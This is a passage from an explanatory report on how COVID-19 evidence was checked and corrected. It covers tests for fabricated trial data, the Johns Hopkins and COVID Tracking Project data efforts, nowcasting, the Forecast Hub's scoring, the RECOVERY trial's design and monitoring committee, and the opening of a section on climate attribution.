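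Alexander says that much of the apparent benefit in published meta-analyses likewise vanished once reviewers removed the Elgazzar trial. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a later meta-analysis from 2026, pooled 40 randomised trials and found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the ratio was 0.93, with a range from 0.74 to 1.18, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm but not with a very large benefit.

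### How the checks work

The simplest check is to compare a paper's totals with public records. The Lancet paper reported 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official count for the whole country was about 70. *Week in review* (Middleton, 2020) credits Australian journalists with noticing the mismatch. The check can be done without access to the paper's data, but only where someone else has counted the same thing.

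Critics can also test whether a paper's numbers fit each other. The margin of error on a death rate depends mostly on how many people died, so a reader can work backwards from the margin to the number of deaths. According to the open letter, the margin for Australia would require about twice as many deaths as the paper reported. Percentages allow a similar test. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* gives the death rate on ivermectin in Surgisphere's first preprint as 0.7%. The preprint had 52 patients on the drug, so a single death would be 1.9%, and 0.7% is impossible. The arithmetic doesn't show who made the error or why, and it may well be a misprint in the later article rather than in the preprint.

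Repeated rows are visible only in the raw data. A trial with 400 patients has 79,800 possible pairs of patients. Suppose the spreadsheet has ten unrelated columns, and any two patients have a one in five chance of matching in each. The chance that a given pair matches in all ten is 1 in 5¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, so there is less than a 1% chance of finding an identical pair anywhere in the trial. Real columns are related, since older patients tend to have more illnesses, and this makes matches more likely, but it doesn't make whole blocks of patients repeat in the same order.

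Baseline balance is a subtler sign of fabrication. When chance assigns patients to two groups, the groups should differ a little at the start, and someone who invents data often makes them too alike. If two groups of 100 are drawn from a population that is half women, their numbers of women will differ by at most one about 17% of the time. For ten unrelated characteristics that each split the population in half, the chance that all ten will be that close is about 1 in 56 million. Groups that differ too much are also suspicious.

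Surgisphere's study wasn't randomised, but its patients looked oddly alike across continents. On every continent, between 9.4% and 10% of them smoked and between 38.4% and 40.8% received antiviral drugs. Smoking and prescribing rates differ far more than that between countries. Even if they did not, chance alone would typically shift the antiviral figure for the 609 Australian patients by about two percentage points.

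The British anaesthetist John Carlisle made the balance test famous. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* recounts that in 2012 he applied it to one researcher's trials and found patterns that proper randomisation was very unlikely to produce. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. The test is less decisive when applied to trials in bulk. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in trials of spine treatment, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. A reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objected that such tests can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can find the cause. The test alone can therefore neither prove fraud nor rule it out.

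### What the spreadsheets revealed

Carlisle had himself built on bad trials. *Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024) describes how he covered his dining table with photocopied papers for two years to produce a review of 737 trials, which he later saw retracted. He then had a chance to examine the data behind papers as an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*.

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020, in print 2021), Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He judged that 73 (14%) contained false data and that 43 (8%) were "zombies", or fatally flawed. He found much higher rates of both when he had individual patient data. Among the 153 trials with such data, he judged that 67 (44%) contained false data and 40 (26%) were zombies. Among the 373 without it, the figures were 6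 (2%) and 3 (1%).

These figures don't establish that 44% is the true rate of fraud or that 2% is the rate that slips past ordinary review. Ioannidis came close to reading them that way in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2021). *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* wrongly gives 44% as the rate among all trials submitted to the journal.

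Suspicious trials were more likely to be among the 153 with data, because in the early years the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when something already looked odd, and later it asked for them routinely only from certain countries. The sample also consists of submissions to one journal in one specialty, many of which the journal would have rejected anyway. Carlisle made the judgements himself, and he counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, so an honest mistake could qualify. Still, his figures show that 2% is a poor guide to how many of the other 373 trials were sound, because nobody had examined their underlying data.

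Later work supports this narrower conclusion. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that identifying a problematic trial often depends on individual patient data, and that such trials looked much like the rest, apart from being single-centre and having fewer authors. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a fairer way to collect these data. For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* asked for data and code from every trial it sent to reviewers, whether or not anyone was suspicious.

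### Should reviewers insist on individual data?

After examining the ivermectin research, Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in September 2021 that meta-analyses based on summary data are inherently unreliable, and that reviewers should exclude any trial whose authors won't share individual participants' records. They said researchers can address privacy concerns by planning early and anonymizing the records (Medical Xpress, 2021).

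In a small hospital, a neighbour can sometimes recognise a patient from their age, sex and date of death, and removing those details also removes some of what a checker needs. But privacy is a weaker excuse for withholding the data than it sounds. The open letter asked Surgisphere for at least the hospital totals. The co-authors' reviewers would have worked in private, and the company still refused them access to the data.

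The better objection is the amount of work the rule requires. Someone has to prepare the file, negotiate access and check the contents, and most reviewers are volunteers. In an emergency, this work delays the evidence. The rule would also exclude honest trials whose ethics committees or national laws forbid sharing, perhaps including the largest and best ones. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022) replied to Lawrence's group in the same journal. Individual data can also be faked without leaving repeated rows, if someone generates the patients with a decent random-number program.

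A sensible compromise would be to ask for the data from every trial, first check the trials that would change the answer, and show the result with and without trials whose data nobody could inspect. In the table of prevention trials, that means starting with the two small ones.

Screening tools are meant to make such judgements less personal. The *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* points out that reviewers normally assess a trial's methods but not whether its data are real. The tool's developers surveyed experts for possible checks, tried these on existing reviews, and had experts vote on which to keep. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) present the resulting tool in *INSPECT-SR*. Several people who had closely examined the ivermectin trials are co-authors, including Nick Brown, James Heathers, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Kyle Sheldrick.

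Such screening can change many reviews. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a test of an earlier tool on 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth. The test excluded 95 trials, about a quarter, and altered 14 reviews, six of them in ways that mattered for the conclusions. Reviewers don't trust trials that fail a screen, but failing doesn't prove a trial false.

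### Do crowds correct science?

The corrections took very different lengths of time:

| Paper | Published | Withdrawn or retracted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere on hydroxychloroquine | 22 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 13 days |
| Surgisphere in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 1 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 34 days |
| Surgisphere on ivermectin | 6 April 2020 | after 4 June 2020 | about 2 months |
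| Egyptian trial of favipiravir against hydroxychloroquine | 31 March 2021 | 18 September 2021 | under 6 months |
| Elgazzar on ivermectin | November 2020 | mid-July 2021 | about 8 months |

The favipiravir trial is the least famous of these. The journal's editors asked for the raw data after readers raised concerns. According to the retraction note for Dabbous, El‑Sayed and colleagues (2021), the authors supplied several versions of the dataset, none of which fully reproduced the paper's comparison of the two groups at the start of the trial.

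A small number of people did most of this work. The Lancet letter had at least 146 signatories, but most of the checking was done by a few specialists at MORU, whose own trial was at risk. Journalists looked into the company and checked the Australian death figures. A handful of people, mostly unpaid, exposed the flaws in the ivermectin trials. A large audience helped mainly by making these people more likely to notice a paper and journals more likely to answer them. Surgisphere's ivermectin preprint had 15,655 downloads by 28 May 2020. Within two weeks, a new version had replaced the one with the impossible African patients, but its data didn't match its own graph, and it stayed up until the company's more prominent paper was discredited.

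Public critics also made mistakes. One of Gelman's readers worked out that Surgisphere's patients looked so similar across continents probably because the figures came from a table adjusted to make groups comparable. The Lancet's correction gave much the same explanation, but the reader had also concluded that the data were not made up. Chaccour's group had to drop one of its three objections to the second ivermectin preprint because it relied on a death rate from a New York study, and that rate had since been corrected. Other critics talked about the "deep state", which made it easier to dismiss the people who had checked the figures.

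Outsiders also produced plenty of bad evidence. The website ivmmeta.com offered what it called a real-time meta-analysis of ivermectin, which included 67 studies by the time Science-Based Medicine published *The misuse and abuse of meta-analyses*. Gelman's *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022) discusses a version with 29 studies and a risk ratio of 0.33, with a narrow margin of error. Many of those studies were very bad, and as he points out, pooling doesn't help when the biases are large and unknown. The site was open, fast and constantly updated, but adding more studies of that quality only made a wrong answer look more certain.

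The critics who were right could show that numbers were impossible, but they couldn't force anyone to share the data. They got into Elgazzar's data because the file had a weak password. Surgisphere never released its data, and its papers were retracted because the co-authors withdrew their support. A company that holds the only copy of its records, as OpenAI does with its agents' transcripts, may have no co-authors who could do the same.

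## Open data dashboards and shared forecasts

Surgisphere kept its records secret, but anyone could download the count of COVID-19 cases that much of the world's press relied on. People could also see which health departments the figures came from and propose corrections. The count still contained errors, often because the health departments reported late or counted different things.

### The Johns Hopkins dashboard

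On 22 January 2020 Lauren Gardner, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, shared an online map of confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries that she built with a small group of graduate students. *An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) describes how it worked in the first weeks. Until the end of January the team entered every number by hand, usually twice a day. From 1 February a program fetched new totals every 15 minutes from DXY, a website that gathered local media and government reports and was run by members of the Chinese medical community. DXY was often slow to report cases outside mainland China, so the team kept entering those by hand. They found new cases through Twitter, news services and messages from users, and confirmed the numbers with health authorities before publishing them.

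The team's totals matched the daily reports of the World Health Organization and the Chinese disease control agency. The dashboard also showed most newly infected countries before the WHO did; the exceptions were Australia, Hong Kong and Italy. The team was confirming its numbers with the same agencies, so the match mainly shows that it copied official counts quickly and faithfully. Those counts leave out everyone who never had a test.

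The students kept the data in Google Sheets, which US government staff could not download and use. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) phoned contacts at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to ask for another format, according to *‘We Had to Get This Right’*, Johns Hopkins APL's oral history of the project. The laboratory's engineers joined the project on 27 January and moved the data on 4 February to GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps earlier versions of every file.

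The engineers then automated most of the collection. At set times, a server ran a task for each source that fetched the figures and checked them for anomalies before they went into the daily files. Many health departments published numbers only on web pages designed for people to read, so the engineers wrote programs to extract them. These programs break when someone redesigns the page, and one that keeps running may collect the wrong column for weeks. The engineers therefore wanted them to "fail loudly" by stopping and alerting the team. About a year after the launch, the system was collecting 18,000 raw figures every half hour and combining them into hourly updates for roughly 4,000 places.

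Some errors could only be corrected afterwards. When a state suddenly reported a backlog of old deaths, the team tried to move them to the correct dates. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, note that this was possible only when someone knew the true dates, and that other spikes stayed in the data. The team publicly logged its changes and the problems it could not solve. In a note on one Texas county in JHU CSSE's *COVID-19 Data Repository*, the team explained that the headline total on the county's website didn't match the county's own graphs, that the team's figures agreed with the graphs, and that it did not know why the two differed.

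Users could also propose corrections, though the team didn't always act on them. When JHU CSSE closed the repository, a proposed correction to the case and death figures for Saskatchewan, Canada, had been open for a year.

Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023. One of the university's reasons, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world’s leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023), was that US states and counties had been publishing less since 2021. The repository's source list also marks French, German, Portuguese and Hungarian sources as retired, expired or discontinued. Anyone could copy the Johns Hopkins data, but keeping it up to date depended on health departments continuing to publish.

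### The COVID Tracking Project

The dashboard was weakest on testing. A low case count can mean that few people are infected or that few have been tested, so readers need the number of tests to interpret it. But the CDC had never collected complete national testing data for any infectious disease, according to Route Fifty's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021). In April 2020 the agency began building a system to get detailed results from every state, and connecting them all took just over a year.

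Volunteers filled the gap through the COVID Tracking Project, which *The Atlantic*, an American magazine, launched on 7 March 2020 to compile figures on tests, hospital patients and deaths from 56 US states and territories. *Why COVID Tracking Project will stop reporting data March 7*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the founders expected the work to last a few weeks. It lasted a year, and more than 400 people contributed.

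Every afternoon, volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project spent about three hours copying totals by hand from the states' official websites. They also took figures from PDFs and live-streamed press conferences, which automatic tools often could not read. The project had people double-check the numbers before it published them in the early evening, and it warned users that its count would often be behind automated trackers. It kept screenshots of the pages it had used, so anyone who doubted a figure could check what the state had published that day.

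The project had software for collecting data, but the states changed their pages and definitions so often that it relied on "human intelligence first and technology second". It asked volunteer programmers to learn the manual method before they worked on the tools. Johns Hopkins had automated its collection because manual entry could not keep up with thousands of places. The project left county figures to Johns Hopkins and others. Because Johns Hopkins took its US testing and hospital figures from the project, agreement between the two on those figures did not help confirm them.

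The volunteers spent much of their effort on definitions. Suppose a nurse is tested once a week for four weeks, and the clinic takes two swabs each time. Some states would count that as one person tested, some as four "testing encounters", and some as eight specimens. If the nurse tests positive only at the last visit, the positivity rate is 100% when counted by people but 25% when counted by encounters. On 17 September 2020 the project changed how it counted tests in four states, which added 2,136,206 to the national total without any new tests.

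For this reason the COVID Tracking Project refused to publish the share of tests that were positive, and it urged officials not to rely on it when deciding on restrictions. In November 2020 it also removed several national totals from its website. Only about two thirds of states reported how many people had ever been hospitalized, and fewer reported how many had ever been in intensive care, so the national count of patients currently in intensive care was sometimes higher than the count of patients who had ever been there.

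The COVID Tracking Project also gave each state a letter grade for its data. The first grades depended on whether a state published the most basic categories. The project replaced them with a system of 16 factors in five categories, including how well the state presented its figures. The grades measured only completeness, so a state could earn a good one with inaccurate figures or while handling its outbreak badly. The project acknowledged that many people complained about this.

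The COVID Tracking Project's volunteers stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021. Alexis Madrigal, one of the founders, said in Audacy's *Why has The COVID Tracking Project stopped data collection?* that they had always hoped to hand the work back to the federal government, and that federal data had improved. The project had some evidence of this from comparing its hospital figures with the federal health department's, which came partly from hospitals directly. The two sets were very similar after the project allowed for differences in definition and timing.

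### Counts that mixed different things

In May 2020 journalists at *The Atlantic* found that the CDC was counting antibody tests, which detect past infections, together with viral tests, which detect current ones. *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020), the story as republished by Route Fifty, reports that the agency confirmed this and that Pennsylvania, Georgia, Texas and other states were doing the same.

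Counting viral and antibody tests together made the country seem able to test more sick people than it could, and it distorted the share of positive tests. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the WHO treated 10% or less as a sign that a place was testing enough. For example, a hypothetical state that runs 10,000 viral tests and gets 1,200 positives has a share of 12%, which misses the target. If it adds 5,000 antibody tests, of which 150 are positive, the share becomes 1,350 out of 15,000, or 9%. The state now appears to meet the target, although it has found no additional infectious people.

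Pennsylvania made the problem worse in how it dated antibody tests. Spotlight PA (2020) reported that the state assigned positive results to the day the patient's symptoms began, but negative results to the day the laboratory reported them. The negatives were therefore counted in recent days and the positives in earlier weeks.

National testing figures looked encouraging at the time. Live Science reported that daily tests rose from roughly 147,000 in mid-April to over 413,000 by 20 May, while the share of positives fell from 10% to 6%. Some of that improvement was probably real, but nobody could work out how much without separating the tests.

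Trackers also disagreed about which deaths to count, even though deaths seem easier to define. New York City reported thousands of "probable" COVID-19 deaths that New York State left out. The website Worldometer included them, the COVID Tracking Project did not, and Johns Hopkins included them on its world map but not on its US map.

### Late reports and nowcasting

Reports of an event can arrive days or weeks after it happens. Laboratories and health departments slowed down at weekends and caught up early the next week, so the COVID Tracking Project advised using 7-day or 14-day averages.

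Averages smooth out the weekly pattern, but whoever compiles the data must also choose which date to use. Suppose that on a Friday a state enters five tests, two from that day, two from Thursday and one from Wednesday. The state might report two new tests for Friday, while the project would report five. Johns Hopkins also counted cases and deaths by the date of the report, which assigns old events to new dates. Our World in Data warned users in *Data on COVID-19 (coronavirus)* that this method can produce sudden jumps or even negative numbers when a country corrects its history. Counting by the date of the event avoids that and gives a more accurate curve, but the last part is always incomplete, so an epidemic can appear to be ending whenever you look at it.

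Nowcasting means correcting recent counts for events that have happened but have not yet been reported. The simplest method is to divide the count so far by the share of reports that has normally arrived by this stage. If 60% of a week's events are normally reported by now, 90 reports imply about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 events. With invented figures for the two weeks before, the correction reverses the trend:

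| Week | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 96 | 100% | 96 |
| Last week | 102 | 85% | 120 |
| This week | 90 | 60% | 150 |

The raw counts fell by 12% in the latest week, but the estimated number of events rose by 25%.

Chance makes the estimate uncertain. If each event has a 60% probability of having been reported by now, 90 reports are compatible with roughly 130 to 170 events, which is still above last week's 120. A change in the reporting delay could cause a larger error. If the laboratories have sped up and 75% of reports are already in, there were 120 events this week and no rise. If they are overwhelmed and only 50% are in, there were 180. Laboratories are most likely to fall behind when cases are rising fast, so the usual correction will tend to be too small when officials most need it.

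To estimate the usual reporting delay, analysts need the count for a past week both as it stood at the time and as it stands now. A database that overwrites its old figures loses the earlier count. The Johns Hopkins files on GitHub preserved it. Analysts need the same history for any record that fills up late, including databases of AI incidents.

### The English spreadsheet error

Late reports usually follow a pattern that analysts can learn, but the English cases that went missing in autumn 2020 did not. Public Health England, which compiled test results, was loading them into an old spreadsheet format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, and once a file was full the remaining cases were lost. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases did not reach the national figures on time. The patients had received their results, but the contact tracers, who phone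 people an infected person may have exposed, got the cases only days later.

The Johns Hopkins engineers had tried to avoid this kind of silent failure. Comparing the number of cases that went into each file with the number that came out would have revealed it on the first day.

The accident also let researchers study the effects of delayed contact tracing, which no ethics committee would have let them cause deliberately. The lost cases were spread unevenly across England, apparently by chance. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared areas where tracers had received many cases late with similar areas where they had received few, and followed infections and deaths for six weeks. They estimated that properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases missed at first.

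These effects are very large, and the estimates assume that the badly affected areas were not already heading for a worse autumn. Other evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies of contact tracing and called the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Twelve were modelling exercises that reported modest benefits. The other was a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system. The review rated this study as high quality but classed its result as not suggesting a benefit. That is hard to reconcile with Fetzer and Graeber's estimate, whether or not the study is theirs.

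### The Forecast Hub

Even accurate counts describe only the past, and hospitals needed to know how many staff and beds to have ready next month. Dozens of teams began publishing forecasts in March 2020, but the forecasts were hard to compare because they used different formats and covered different places and dates. In early April the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect them. By May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models.

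Each week, teams submitted forecasts of outcomes such as deaths in a given state one to four weeks ahead. A full forecast consisted of 23 numbers, each with its own probability. For example, a team might forecast a 5% chance of fewer than 40 deaths and a 95% chance of fewer than 130. The organisers announced in advance that they would score forecasts of deaths against the Johns Hopkins data, and they archived every submission publicly. A team with several similar models had to say beforehand which one would count, so it couldn't pick the best-scoring one afterwards.

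Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, teams sent or updated 230 (6%) more than a day after the deadline. The Hub relied on these teams' word that they were fixing mistakes in their code and had used no newer data.

The scoring rule rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. The score for a single range is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For a range meant to contain the outcome half the time, the penalty is four times the distance by which it misses. Suppose a state has 30 deaths. A forecast of 40 to 60 scores 20 for its width and 4 × 10 = 40 for the miss, or 60 in total. A narrower forecast of 48 to 52 scores 4 + 4 × 18 = 76. A wider forecast of 20 to 80 contains the outcome but still scores 60 for its width. The Hub's score is a weighted average over many ranges, and the penalty for a miss is steeper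 for ranges meant to contain the outcome more often.

The Hub also combined the forecasts. From late July 2020, it took the median of all the models' numbers at each of the 23 probabilities. Cramer and colleagues compared the combined forecast with 27 other models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a margin based on past changes.

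The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline, and the best single model had 37% less, but nobody could have known in spring 2020 which model that would be. Nine of the other 26 models did no better than the baseline, and one had more than three times the baseline's error. Some of the best models used only counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, so more data did not guarantee a better forecast.

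The combined forecast's uncertainty ranges were also more reliable than most. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of three models did so less than 35% of the time. It was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every state and territory studied. It made the single best prediction less often than any other model, but it did well overall because it was seldom far off.

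The combined forecast was least reliable when the epidemic changed direction. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and combining them did not remove this shared error. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The worst week for the four-week-ahead forecasts was in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 models beat the combination. Using a median to combine the forecasts probably makes this worse, because it discards extreme forecasts, and the first model to predict a sharp turn correctly will look extreme.

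Forecasts were also less accurate further into the future. The error was about 76% larger at four weeks ahead than at one week. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise.

Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasts on turning points alone, because a model that predicts a surge every week will be right whenever one comes, and the test ignores its false alarms. Predicting past turns correctly is therefore not enough reason to rely on a model next time. False alarms are easy to count in the Hub's archive, but the archive can't be used to tell which features made a model better, because the teams' models differed in many ways at once and the Hub did not ask teams to run versions with one feature removed.

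## Studies whose methods were fixed before the emergency

The organisers of the Forecast Hub announced their scoring rule before anyone knew how many people would die, so no team could pick a flattering measure afterwards. Fixing the methods in advance is harder for a drug trial or a study of a heatwave, because someone has to design the whole study while doctors, officials or reporters are already asking for the answer. The researchers running a British drug trial and an international group of climate scientists managed it by using methods worked out earlier, though both groups ran into something they had not planned for.

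### Ten days from draft to first patient

RECOVERY, the trial that settled the hydroxychloroquine question for hospital patients, started very quickly. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, report that its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, sent it for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March, and randomised the first patient on 19 March. Approval therefore took six days at most. (*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* gives nine days from submission to the start of recruitment, which doesn't fit these dates.)

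Much of what the trial needed existed before the pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research had a network that supported trials in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and 176 NHS organisations took part in the trial. A government advisory group on new respiratory viruses chose which treatments to test first. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the trial's design to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s, whose organisers found that busy hospitals could take part if enrolling a patient took hardly any work.

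To enrol a patient in RECOVERY, a doctor obtained consent and filled in a web form, including whether any of the drugs was unavailable or unsuitable. A computer then assigned the patient at random to one of the remaining options, with usual care twice as likely as any particular drug. There was no placebo, and the doctor prescribed the drug in the ordinary way. Staff filled in one more form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days in the trial. The trial team also used NHS records and national registries, eventually more than 25 datasets, which helped them follow patients who moved between hospitals. For the dexamethasone comparison, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) had complete information on the main outcomes for 99.9% of participants.

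The drugs also shared a comparison group. Suppose testing a drug means giving it to 2,000 patients and comparing them with 4,000 on usual care. Testing four drugs in separate trials would take 24,000 patients, but testing them in a single trial would take 12,000, provided every patient could take any of the drugs.

Even so, each drug tested left fewer patients for the others, and the first wave faded after eight to ten weeks. From April 2020 the investigators added most new treatments using a factorial design, in which each patient is assigned at random, separately for each of several treatments, to get it or not. For example, about half of the patients on aspirin, and about half of those not on it, might also get the anti-inflammatory drug colchicine, so the same patients help test both drugs. The aspirin and colchicine comparisons each included more than 10,000 patients.

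The protocol left much open. The planned sample size was "as many as possible", and there was no strict rule for when to stop. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that an early version listed the antiviral drug interferon beta, which a later version replaced with the antibiotic azithromycin. The investigators had fixed the parts that someone could change to suit the results: random assignment, the main outcome (death from any cause within 28 days), and who could see the data before the trial ended. When they later settled on 2,000 patients for dexamethasone, they did not know how well the drug was working.

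Few other trials could have given a clear answer. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), two FDA officials, found that only about 5% of COVID-19 trial arms (groups assigned to a particular treatment) were both randomised and large enough. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers 251 randomised trials, with a median of 101 patients. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 25% to 20%. In a trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 on usual care, about 10 patients would die on the drug and 12 or 13 on usual care, and the difference would be statistically significant less than one time in ten. With 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care, the chance of a significant difference would be over 95%, even with a stricter threshold.

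### The committee that saw the results

Someone has to look at a trial's results while it is running, in case a drug is killing people or works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it. Investigators who see the results may be tempted to change the trial in response. RECOVERY gave this job to an unpaid data monitoring committee nominated by the chief investigators. The account by Sandercock and colleagues is the committee members' description of their own work.

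The committee had a slight connection to the trial through two non-voting statisticians, Jonathan Emberson and Natalie Staplin, who ran each analysis independently of each other and compared their answers. Both worked at Oxford, which ran the trial, and both later helped write the dexamethasone paper. The trial office had internal barriers to keep the interim results from the other investigators.

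The committee first met on 31 March 2020, and then every two weeks until the end of July. Each extra look at the data, like each extra outcome tested, gives a useless drug another chance to appear to make a difference. With ten looks and the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug would appear to make a difference about one time in five. The committee therefore decided not to recommend stopping early for benefit unless deaths were lower than under usual care by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors (a measure of the variation expected from chance). At any one look, a useless drug has about a 0.27% chance of differing from usual care by at least three standard errors in either direction, so the chance of a false alarm over ten looks is at most about 2.7%.

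By 13 May the trial had 1,387 patients on hydroxychloroquine and 2,813 on usual care. A slightly higher proportion of those on the drug were dying, but chance could explain the difference, and the committee let the trial continue. Nine days later the Surgisphere paper appeared, and the UK medicines regulator wrote to tell the investigators to stop recruiting for the hydroxychloroquine arm immediately. The committee reviewed the trial's data over a holiday weekend. It refused the regulator's request for death rates by treatment group, because it feared that unfinished figures could leak or lead someone to end the arm too early. Recruitment continued until 4 June, when the committee saw that the data effectively ruled out even a modest benefit. The investigators closed the arm and announced the result the next day.

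In the final results, 27.0% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 25.0% on usual care, a rate ratio of 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). This interval excludes the 34% increase reported in the Surgisphere paper. Doctors had worried that the drug would disturb heart rhythm, but *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020) reports no difference in new major rhythm problems and a small excess of cardiac deaths (0.4 percentage points).

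In hindsight, stopping recruitment in May would have reduced precision only slightly, since only 174 more patients joined the hydroxychloroquine arm after 13 May. But many people would probably have thought a halt confirmed the paper, much as ethics committees later held the paper's claims against the COPCOV prevention trial. The trial's committee could resist pressure to stop because it had randomised data of its own, which the regulator did not have.

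### Dexamethasone

Doctors disagreed about steroids in spring 2020. Many guidelines advised against them, Chinese guidance recommended them for severe cases, and in some groups of patients half were getting them. By 28 May, the RECOVERY trial had data on 1,998 patients assigned to dexamethasone, who were 14% less likely to die than those on usual care. But among patients who didn't need oxygen, the drug appeared to cause significant harm. The trial's committee wanted complete follow-up before any announcement. The investigators closed recruitment on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June, 99 days after they began writing the protocol.

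Horby and colleagues give these final figures for deaths within 28 days:

| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care | Age-adjusted ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% of 324 | 41.4% of 683 | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% of 1,279 | 26.2% of 2,604 | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.8% of 501 | 14.0% of 1,034 | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% of 2,104 | 25.7% of 4,321 | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

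Among patients on ventilators, the drug lowered the death rate by 12.1 percentage points, or about one death prevented for every eight patients treated. Among those on oxygen alone, it prevented about one death for every 34. The apparent harm to the healthiest group had shrunk by the end, and what remained could have been due to chance. If the committee had released the May figures, doctors might have treated that harm as established.

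Patients and staff knew who was getting the drug, which matters less for deaths than for an outcome like pain. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points to other weaknesses. The trial grouped together patients on very different amounts of oxygen, and the death rate on usual care was high, so the benefit may be smaller in other hospitals.

The lack of replication is a bigger gap. According to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, the pooled result depended strongly on RECOVERY, and researchers stopped testing steroids after RECOVERY came out. A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence against a drug, for the reason given above, but doctors around the world were still relying mainly on one trial.

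### Results by press release

The investigators first announced both results in press releases. An emergency-medicine blogger, in First10EM's *Dexamethasone for COVID*, called having only a press release for a week "a really bad way to practice medicine". The preprint by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020), *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, is dated 22 June, six days after the dexamethasone announcement. Until then, doctors couldn't check whether the two groups had been similar at the start, and the groups turned out to differ in age.

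RECOVERY's own committee also had to respond to incomplete results from another trial. On 19 November 2020, REMAP-CAP's investigators announced a 99.75% probability that tocilizumab, which dampens inflammation, was better than no such treatment. This was based on their first 303 patients, and they did not say what the benefit was or how large it was. The committee was meeting that day, and RECOVERY had already enrolled 1,858 patients in its own tocilizumab comparison. Because the announcement gave so little information, the committee recommended that RECOVERY continue. RECOVERY's final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that the drug reduced deaths and showed that it also helped patients who were already on dexamethasone.

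The dexamethasone announcement at least gave the size of the effect. The investigators were right not to wait six more days for the full paper, because about one more patient would have died for every eight ventilated patients who went without the drug as a result. They could still have answered most of the objection by releasing the main tables on the same day as the announcement.

### How much did climate change matter?

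After a flood or a heatwave, people ask climate scientists whether climate change caused it. Nobody can run a randomised trial on the climate, and most kinds of extreme weather also happened before humans changed it. World Weather Attribution, an international group, therefore estimates how much climate change altered the probability of an event at least as extreme. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the group's method, based on about two dozen studies over four years.

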